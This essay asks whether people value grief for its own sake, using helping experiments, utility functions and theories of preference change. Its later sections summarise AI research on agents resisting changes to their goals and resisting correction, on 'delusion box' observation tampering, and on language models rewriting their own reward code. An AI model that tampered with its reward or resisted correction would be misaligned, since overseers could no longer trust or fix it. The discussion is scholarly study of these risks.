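Psychologists have come close to doing this. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984) put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood and gave them a placebo. They led half of each group to believe that the drug would stop ordinary events from changing their mood for a while. The other half believed that their mood could still change. Everyone then had a chance to help someone.

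Sad people helped more than people in a neutral mood only if they thought their own mood could improve. Happy people helped more in either case. The researchers concluded that sad people help to cheer themselves up, whereas happy people help as a side effect of their mood.

This experiment does test a wish for a feeling, or at least for relief from one. It also avoids the problem of imagination, because the participants believed that helping had no effect on their mood and didn't have to imagine it. But they wanted to stop being sad, while Yudkowsky wanted to go on being unhappy about deaths.

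The same method could test his side of the question. Researchers could take people who were about to hear of a real disaster, persuade half of them that distress makes no difference to how much anyone helps, and then offer them all a pill that would supposedly prevent any distress. If the persuaded half refused the pill as often as the others, a belief that distress leads people to help would not explain their refusals. They might still be refusing to avoid other effects, such as looking callous to the researchers, and ruling out each of these would take a further experiment.

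### Taking the shocks for Elaine

If people help in order to improve their own mood, compassion may be less generous than it looks. *Empathy-based helping* (1987) applied this idea to people who feel for someone in trouble. On this account, sharing another person's suffering makes them sad, and they help so that they will feel less sad.

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades testing explanations of this kind against the hypothesis that empathy makes people want the other person's good for its own sake. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes the general method. Researchers vary how much empathy people feel for someone in need and whether helping is the best way for them to get some benefit for themselves. People who want only that benefit should stop helping when there is an easier way to get it.

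In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 students watched a young woman, Elaine, receive electric shocks on what they believed was live television. They were watching a recording of an actress. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place. Some students knew they could leave if they refused, while others knew they would have to watch eight more rounds. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

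| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to go on watching | 64% | 82% |

Students who felt little for Elaine mostly left if they could. If the others had only wanted to stop feeling upset, many of them should have left too, because leaving was easier than taking the shocks. Each group had only eleven people, so one student's choice changes a group's percentage by nine points, but Batson's team found the same pattern with other ways of varying escape and with another person in need. The exception was a version in which the shocks would be clearly painful, where even students with a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could. One would expect this if they cared about Elaine but cared more about avoiding severe pain.

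A good objection to this is that people who feel strongly for someone may expect to stay upset after they leave the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates this by asking whether you could leave your mother in grave distress and then forget about her. Helping would then be the only way for such people to relieve their own distress, so an egoist would predict the same results as Batson. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the other person. People with more empathy still helped more when they expected to forget easily.

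Another experiment tested whether people help because they fear looking bad. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could volunteer to spend time with her. Half of them believed that nobody would ever know if they refused. High empathy led to more help whether or not anyone would know. But students could still believe that God would know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has ruled out fear of divine punishment as a motive. It also notes that people might help to follow a cultural norm, or might help out of habit without pursuing any goal at the time.

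The worry about small samples has eased somewhat. In 2018, William McAuliffe and his colleagues ran a preregistered online study of 680 people and clearly confirmed that empathy leads to more helping. The result doesn't show why, because the rival explanations were all proposed to explain that link.

Batson's experiments on concern for others make it harder to believe that everyone who helps is trying to manage their own feelings, which counts against the egoist's claim that the mother saved her son for the relief. They don't show whether people want to feel concern. A student who took Elaine's place might have been delighted to learn that Elaine was an actress, and might have had no wish to go on feeling sorry for anyone.

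The possibility that someone is following a norm matters more for grief than for helping. Adam may assign grieving a value of 8 because that is what a decent person does. He would then value any other response just as much if decency required it. He would still pass the test, because he doesn't want to grieve for its effects. Holding the effects fixed can show that he values something other than the effects, but not whether he values the feeling itself or following the norm.

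### Wanting to feel bad

Psychologists have also directly studied what people want to feel. In 2008, Maya Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross told people they were about to play a computer game. Some games required the player to confront enemies, and others didn't. People who expected a confrontation were more inclined to listen to angry music and recall events that had made them angry, although they didn't expect to enjoy it. Anger also improved their performance in the confrontational games but not in the others.

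The players wanted an unpleasant feeling when it would be useful and wanted it less when it wouldn't, as we would expect if everyone were like Ben. This refutes the idea that people only want to feel good, and it gives Eby a good example of someone wanting to be upset for a purpose. But it doesn't show that whenever people want an unpleasant feeling, they want it for a purpose. The researchers chose a feeling that was obviously useful for the task, and nobody thinks a video game merits anger.

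Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The secret to happiness*, studied a case closer to Adam's. They asked 2,324 university students in eight countries which emotions they felt and wanted to feel, and how satisfied they were with their lives. They also measured symptoms of depression. Students who felt more of what they wanted to feel tended to be happier. This was true even of those who wanted to feel pleasant emotions less, or unpleasant emotions more, than they did (about a tenth of the students in each case). It also held when the researchers controlled for how far apart the wanted and actual emotions were.

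In a statement quoted by The Independent, Tamir took this to mean that happiness includes having emotions "that you think are the right ones to have". But the students had reported which emotions they wanted, and a person can want an emotion without thinking it right. Someone may want to be angrier because they think an injustice deserves anger, or because they want to stop losing arguments with a landlord. In either case, they would count as wanting more anger and might be more satisfied if they got it.

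The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who are content with their lives may be content with their feelings too, and so report wanting roughly what they have. And if feeling the right thing does make people happier, that happiness is another effect that could explain why they want the feeling. Ben could want to grieve because he expects to be more satisfied with his life if he has feelings he approves of. A person who valued grief for its own sake would presumably get the same satisfaction, but as a by-product.

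*Desired emotions across cultures*, by Tamir, Cieciuch and colleagues from the same group, helps to explain where such wishes come from. It proposes that people want emotions that are consistent with their values. If so, a woman who cares a great deal about loyalty would want to feel grief when a friend dies. That seems plausible, and it fits Scheffler's view that grief is part of valuing someone. It also fits Eby's view, if the woman thinks that grief keeps people loyal.

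### What choices leave open

An ingenious researcher could find a situation in which grief had no effect on Adam's and Ben's families, and then tell the two men apart by their choices alone. In other cases, no choice a person can actually make would reveal the difference. Economists encountered this problem when they began to model anxiety.

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus described a class of preferences in which an agent can care about when it learns the result of a lottery, as well as about the result. Caplin and Leahy, whose theory lets anxiety and hope count towards utility, noted that many different psychological models reduce to the same Kreps–Porteus preferences. One investor may want news early because waiting makes her anxious, and another because she hates surprises. If the two always make the same choices, we can't tell from their choices which one is anxious.

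A formula in Caplin (2011), *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, makes the problem precise. Suppose a person may or may not develop a serious disease in ten years' time, and believes with probability p that they will stay healthy. In a simple version of the formula, their utility is

wp + (1 − w)h

where h is 1 if they stay healthy and 0 if they don't. The weight w measures how much they care about living in hope during those ten years, compared with what happens at the end.

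If their belief is accurate, the expected value of h is also p. Expected utility is therefore wp + (1 − w)p, which equals p for any w. Someone with a w of 0.9, who cares mostly about hope, will pay as much for a treatment as someone with a w of 0, who doesn't care about hope. Neither has any reason to seek or avoid a test that can't improve their health. Two people could value a feeling this differently and still make the same choices all their lives.

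In Caplin's own version, hope can have a different weight when the person turns out to be healthy than when they turn out to be ill. Someone whose weights differ wants early information if the weight is larger in the healthy case and avoids it if the weight is smaller. This choice depends only on the difference between the two weights, so weights of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same decisions about information as weights of 0.2 and 0.1. We can therefore learn from these decisions that hope matters to someone, but not how much.

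To tell the two people in the simple version apart, we need a case in which belief and reality differ. Suppose the real chance of staying healthy is 0.9 but the person believes it is only 0.5. Expected utility is then

0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w

For the person who doesn't care about hope, this is 0.9, the same as if they had known the truth. For the one with a w of 0.9, it is 0.54, because they spend ten years needlessly afraid. But nobody can choose to believe 0.5 while knowing that the chance is 0.9. Caplin accepts this, and treats preferences over such combinations as thought experiments in the spirit of Savage, who also needed people to rank things that could never happen. Someone else, such as a doctor who withheld good news, could create such a combination, and we could ask each person how much they would mind, but we would again be relying on their imagination.

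The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer think that economists shouldn't try to go further. In "The Case for Mindless Economics", which they circulated in 2005, they argued that economic models are about choices, and that a utility function in such a model compactly describes what someone chooses, not what goes on in their head. Evidence about feelings or the brain therefore can't refute the model, and economists can treat two models that predict the same choices as the same model. Psychologists may ask whether hope or health motivated the patient, but that is a different question, which they study with different evidence.

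This rule is sensible for economists who want to predict what people will buy. It guards against the easy mistake of telling a story about anxiety that fits some surprising choices, then treating the fit as evidence of anxiety. The rule is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a man values his grief for its own sake. Sotala makes a similar complaint about treating preferences as black boxes. Doing so lets economists model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, but it leaves out both the difference between wanting something and liking it and cases like the addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't.

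Other economists have responded by collecting evidence other than choices. Caplin lists self-reported feelings, records of time use, eye tracking and physiological measures, but he calls such data challenging to use because researchers must first decide which states matter and how to measure them. For the patient, this response seems right. If one person lies awake for years and another with the same prospects sleeps well, we learn something about their fear that we could not learn from their choices.

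Measuring a feeling doesn't show how much a person minds it. A racing heart shows that someone is afraid, and perhaps how afraid, but not how much they would give up to avoid the fear. Measurements show even less about why someone wants to grieve. A blood test might confirm that Adam and Ben are equally distressed at the funeral, and both would agree that they were, but they differ in why they want the distress. We have to ask them about that, and people are probably better at reporting that they are sad than at explaining why they want to be.

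Their answers are stronger evidence when combined with changes in what they believe. If Ben lost his belief about his family over several years and then stopped caring whether he mourned, that would be good evidence of his motive, whatever he had said before. If Adam still cared after a similar loss of belief, his claim would be more credible, though he might still be following a norm. No physiological measure comes close to the listing of brain code that Eby asked for, but this slower kind of evidence could have shifted either his view or Yudkowsky's.

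## Which self's preferences judge a change in feeling?

Suppose Adam wants to grieve for his friend for its own sake, and the evidence for this is as good as it could be. A doctor offers him a safe pill that would end his grief for good without making him less kind to the living. If he takes it, he will be glad by tomorrow that he did. Adam has to decide whether that future gladness is a reason to take the pill.

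In a 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky said that if all his unhappiness were going to be eliminated, his current self would be unhappy to learn that his nature and goals would change, though his future self would not be. Another commenter restated the argument, saying that when people change their preferences so that they are satisfied, they go against the preferences they have now. The commenter added that people would otherwise simply choose to become "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

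### What the pill would have to remove

Doctors already have a candidate for such a pill, though not a safe one. *The Pill That Promises to Cure Grief* (Unpublished, 2025) describes the use of naltrexone for prolonged grief, on the premise that some mourners become addicted to the person they lost. Naltrexone blocks the body's own opioids, and Kara Thieleman, a grief researcher at Arizona State University, sees no reason to think it would affect only that relationship. She worries that it would make people less able to feel close to anyone. Someone who refuses the imaginary pill may be refusing because they assume it would have similar side effects.

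*Soothing the Sad Savage*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a cleaner case from *Head Case*, Menand's (2010) New Yorker article about psychiatry. Menand imagines a pill that relieves the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite of bereavement without weakening the mourner's love or memory. These symptoms would pass in six months anyway, so the pill only lets mourners feel today as they will feel then. Menand guesses that most people would still refuse it. He connects this refusal with "pharmacological Calvinism", the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman's name for the view that happiness is worthless unless you have worked for it.

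Another possible explanation is that people who refuse Menand's pill just want to spend those six months grieving, as the interaction term in the four-outcome function implies. They can't be protecting their future character, because the pill doesn't change what sort of person they end up as. Adam's pill, however, is permanent, and it might change what he wants as well as what he feels.

Adam's present utility function is −100D − 5G + 8DG, where D is his friend's death and G is his grief. After the death, his utility is −97 if he grieves and −100 if he doesn't. If he lost the wish to grieve, his function would be −100D − 5G. A pill could remove the grief, the wish or both.

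| Adam's choice | Utility by his present function | Is he content with his feelings afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every pill | −97 | Yes |
| Remove only the grief | −100 | No, he wants to grieve |
| Remove only the wish to grieve | −97 | No, he wants to stop grieving |
| Remove both | −100 | Yes |

The doctor can promise Adam contentment only if the pill removes both his pain and his desire to feel it. But this doesn't favour the pill, because Adam is also content with his feelings if he refuses it. The doctor might reply that Adam is better off taking the pill, since he then has no pain. But we can't show this by comparing −97 on one utility function with −100 on another, just as we can't compare two people's utilities. We could compare the amounts of pain directly, but Adam doesn't judge his life by pain alone.

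The present self's objection has a weakness too. Suppose a man took the pill years ago, and his doctor now offers him an antidote that would let him grieve for his friend. His current utility function assigns −105 to grieving and −100 to feeling nothing, so he refuses. If the present self always decides, he should have refused the pill and should now refuse the antidote, so the rule doesn't show which life is better.

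Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, raise the general question by asking which preferences should guide a student's choice of course when the student's preferred career may change during it. They distinguish between changes that come from learning about the world and fundamental changes in what someone wants. The distinction helps Adam a little. He would have a reason to defer to his later self if that self had discovered something about grief, but the pill teaches him nothing.

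One can also deny that either self's preferences settle the matter. Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, argues that a loss gives us a reason to grieve, and that the pain of grief gives us a reason to avoid it. He thinks the reason to grieve usually has priority, though he allows that the pain may count for more beyond some level of suffering. Few people, he says, would think it right to prevent their grief for someone they loved by taking a nice vacation. This priority would explain why the man should take the antidote even though he doesn't want it. But the explanation relies on the claim that grief is fitting, which no utility function can establish.

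### Feelings the earlier self would not miss

In the 2009 thread, a commenter who was one of Eby's clients accepted that removing some bad feelings would be wrong. For example, he would not be happy to hear that a dictatorship's army was looking for a way to eliminate guilt about killing. But he thought people could lose a wide range of negative feelings without violating their original preferences. His test was whether the person before the change would object to how they behaved after it, and he admitted that the line was hard to draw.

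That test is too narrow for Adam, who would treat people just as well after taking the pill. He objects to what he would feel, or fail to feel. The commenter's main point still holds if we ask instead whether the earlier self objects to anything about the later one. Most people who have stage fright don't want it for its own sake and could lose it without regret. Eby pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had suggested, in the essay "Serious Stories", that getting rid of unnecessary and soul-crushing pain would be useful.

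Adam might even accept a pill for some of his grief. If the value of grieving halves each year, as in the earlier calculation, he would want to stop after about eight months. He would still refuse a pill with permanent effects then if he expected to lose other friends and wanted to grieve for them.

Eby was less worried about changing preferences by mistake. He thought preferences are mostly independent, so someone who made a change that clashed with the rest of their morality would notice and change again. This safeguard is reasonable for small changes, but it fails for a pill that removes both the grief and the wish to grieve, because Adam would need that wish to notice that something was missing.

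### Wanting to want

Adam's present utility function assigns the same utility whether or not he keeps the wish to grieve, as long as he grieves. But Yudkowsky objected to a change in his goals as well as his feelings. We need preferences about preferences to represent that objection.

Jeffrey discussed preferences about preferences in "Preference among Preferences", which The Journal of Philosophy published in July 1974. His example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. These preferences are consistent because they rank different pairs of propositions, one about what he does and the other about what he prefers. Jeffrey's theory treats everything an agent ranks as a proposition and gives each proposition a desirability, so it can include both rankings. He reprinted the paper, with revisions, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*.

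Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the smoker is thinking about tomorrow and considers three possibilities.

| Tomorrow | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.5 | 4 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.4 | 0 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.1 | 10 |

Smoking has a desirability of 4. Abstaining has a desirability of (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2, because it would probably mean a day of craving. So he prefers smoking. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of only (0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.9, or about 2.2, while preferring to abstain has a desirability of 10, so he would much rather be someone who prefers to abstain.

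The two rankings can differ only because he might not act on his preference. If he were certain to smoke when he preferred smoking and to abstain when he preferred abstaining, "I smoke" and "I prefer smoking" would be true in exactly the same cases, so they would be equally desirable. The same would hold for "I abstain" and "I prefer abstaining". Anyone who ranked smoking above abstaining would then also have to rank preferring smoking above preferring abstaining.

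The calculation doesn't determine which preference should take priority. If the smoker's only options tonight are to smoke or abstain, his wish to have a different preference doesn't change how desirable either option is. That wish matters when he can do something about the preference itself, such as joining a programme that reduces cravings. A rule that the higher-order preference always takes priority would give bad results in some cases. Suppose a man wants to grieve for his brother but wishes he didn't want to, because his family taught him that mourning is weak. He might do better to drop that wish, much as Yudkowsky dropped his sense that he ought to want an end to all suffering.

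In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) roughly defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He proposes that valuing something is desiring to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't therefore desires the drug without valuing it.

Lewis's proposal suits grief quite well. A man who grieves wants his friend back, so if he wants to grieve, part of what he wants is to keep wanting his friend back. On this proposal, that means he values his friend's life. But people can also want a desire for its effects. Ben might want to long for his dead friend because he thinks people who feel such longing keep their families together. We would still have to ask whether he wanted the longing for its own sake, so the proposal doesn't remove the problem of telling Adam and Ben apart.

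### Goals about one's own goals

We can now add Adam's wish to the function. Let W be 1 if he wants to grieve at his friend's death and 0 if he doesn't, and suppose he values having this wish at 2:

U = −100D − 5G + 8DG + 2W

By his present standards after the death, refusing every pill is worth −95, removing only the wish −97, removing only the grief −98, and removing both −100. The pill that removes both, which is meant to make him content, is now the worst of the four options.

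Most agents have a simpler reason to keep their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone changing them, whatever they are. This reason doesn't apply to goals that are only means to something else, which an agent should revise as it learns.

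Bostrom's agent wants to keep its goals so that something else will get done, while Adam values his wish to grieve even if losing it would change nothing else. Caring about one's own goals can also be a reason to change them. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. If it isn't compassionate yet, it can achieve this goal only by changing.

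Bostrom's human example is someone deciding to have a child. They may not like children much but still predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They might have the child because they already want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or because they want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, state the rule behind both cases, which is that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as judged by its current one. They argue that changing the function is sometimes itself part of the best behaviour, as when a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless your utility function changes. This is their reply to the objection that an agent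 could adopt any better behaviour and still keep its current function.

Suppose Dana feels nothing when strangers die, but she values becoming someone who cares about them, for its own sake, at 6. She expects the pain of caring to lower her utility by 4, and she expects no other downside. By her present utility function, she gains 2 from a pill that would make her care, so she should take it. She could give money to strangers without the pill, but that would not make her the person she wants to be. Adam refuses his pill by the same rule, which judges a change in feeling by the agent's present utility function.

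### Scoring the future with today's function or tomorrow's

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent's choices depend heavily on which utility function it uses to judge its future. The paper's agents act in a series of steps, and each action can include replacing the agent's own utility function. Every utility function assigns each step a number from 0 to 1, so the functions share a scale. Total utility is a discounted sum of these numbers, in which each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before.

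One of their examples is a program that plays chess and gets a higher number for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating this option:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now.
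- A realistic agent uses its current function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its choices.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so a score of x at every step adds up to 10x. Suppose also that the program averages 0.6 when it tries to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares, and that the change takes effect at once.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
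| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for such an agent, since nothing can score higher. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might change its function by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally may modify itself, but never in a way that makes its actual choices worse by its original function.

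The doctor who tells Adam how glad he will be invites him to reason like the hedonistic agent. Yudkowsky reasons like the realistic agent, judging the future by the present utility function. But the theorem doesn't show that the present function is the right one to judge by. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original function, and they remark that the realistic agent's success by that measure is nearly a tautology. They also warn that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. A person with cruel values who judged every change by those values would be just as hard to reform.

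Adam's case also differs from the chess program's because the realistic program keeps its function to avoid losing more games, while Adam would be just as good at keeping his friends alive after taking the pill. The theorem can still cover his wish to feel grief if we treat grief as something the agent observes and the original function scores. But it can't cover the 2W term, because Everitt and colleagues assume that utility never depends on the modifications themselves, so their agents have no preferences about which utility function they have. Dana does have such preferences, and she changes her utility function.

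### Grief, real deaths and believed deaths

Even if the present self decides, its values may be easy to satisfy in ways it never intended. "I want to grieve" could mean wanting grief, wanting grief when someone has died, or wanting grief when one believes that someone has died. We can represent these wants by adding 8G, 8DG or 8BG, respectively, to −100D − 5G, where B is 1 if the agent believes the friend is dead.

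| Situation | With 8G | With 8DG | With 8BG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend lives, agent knows, no grief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend lives, agent knows, a drug causes grief | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Friend lives, a delusion that the friend is dead causes grief | 3 | −5 | 3 |
| Friend dies, agent knows and grieves | −97 | −97 | −97 |
| Friend dies, agent knows but is numb, a drug causes grief | −97 | −97 | −97 |
| Friend dies, a delusion that the friend lives prevents grief | −100 | −100 | −100 |

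An agent who simply wants to feel grief can get it from a drug or a delusion while the friend is alive. An agent who wants to grieve when they believe someone has died gets nothing from the drug alone, but would welcome a false report of the friend's death. This absurd preference follows from a utility function that gives a bonus for grief whenever the agent believes a death has occurred. Only an agent who wants to grieve at real deaths is better off without either the drug or the false belief while the friend lives.

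We could try to repair the 8BG version by replacing the bonus with a penalty of 8 for believing someone has died and not grieving. The agent would then no longer want false reports, since grieving at one is worth −5. But after a real death, it would now rather not find out, because knowing and grieving is worth −105, while not knowing is worth −100. A penalty for failing to grieve at a real death avoids this problem, because not knowing would be worth −108, while knowing and grieving would be worth −105.

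Although Adam can only ever act on his beliefs, wanting grief at real deaths differs from wanting it at believed ones when he can choose what to believe. Before taking a pill that would convince him his friend was dead, Adam knows that his friend is alive. He therefore predicts that the pill would cause grief with no death, which he values at −5. The certainty he would have after taking it doesn't affect this calculation. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, where he wanted a life with real complications and not just the feeling that life was complicated.

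Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the same problem in artificial agents in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They argued that an agent designed to maximise a reward signal would use the box, because the reward is part of what it observes. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out such behaviour. A program that would never rewrite its utility function might still alter the chessboard software to report wins it hadn't earned.

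In 2021 Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two co-authors distinguished tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and described designs that remove the incentive for each. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were easy to cheat at. In fewer than 1% of trials on a later task, the models rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that.

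The table still treats natural grief and drug-induced grief as equally good after a real death. Kahane distinguishes them by comparing grief with belief. If a pill makes me believe something true, my belief conforms to the evidence but isn't based on it. Similarly, a numb man who takes a drug in order to grieve feels what his friend's death gives him reason to feel, but only because of the drug. Kahane thinks this is second best but better than feeling nothing. The man took the drug because his friend had died, so he was responding to the death indirectly. If Adam agrees, he could give natural grief a value of 8 and drug-induced grief a value of, say, 6. He would then take the drug if he were numb at the funeral, because grieving would be worth 1 more to him than feeling nothing.
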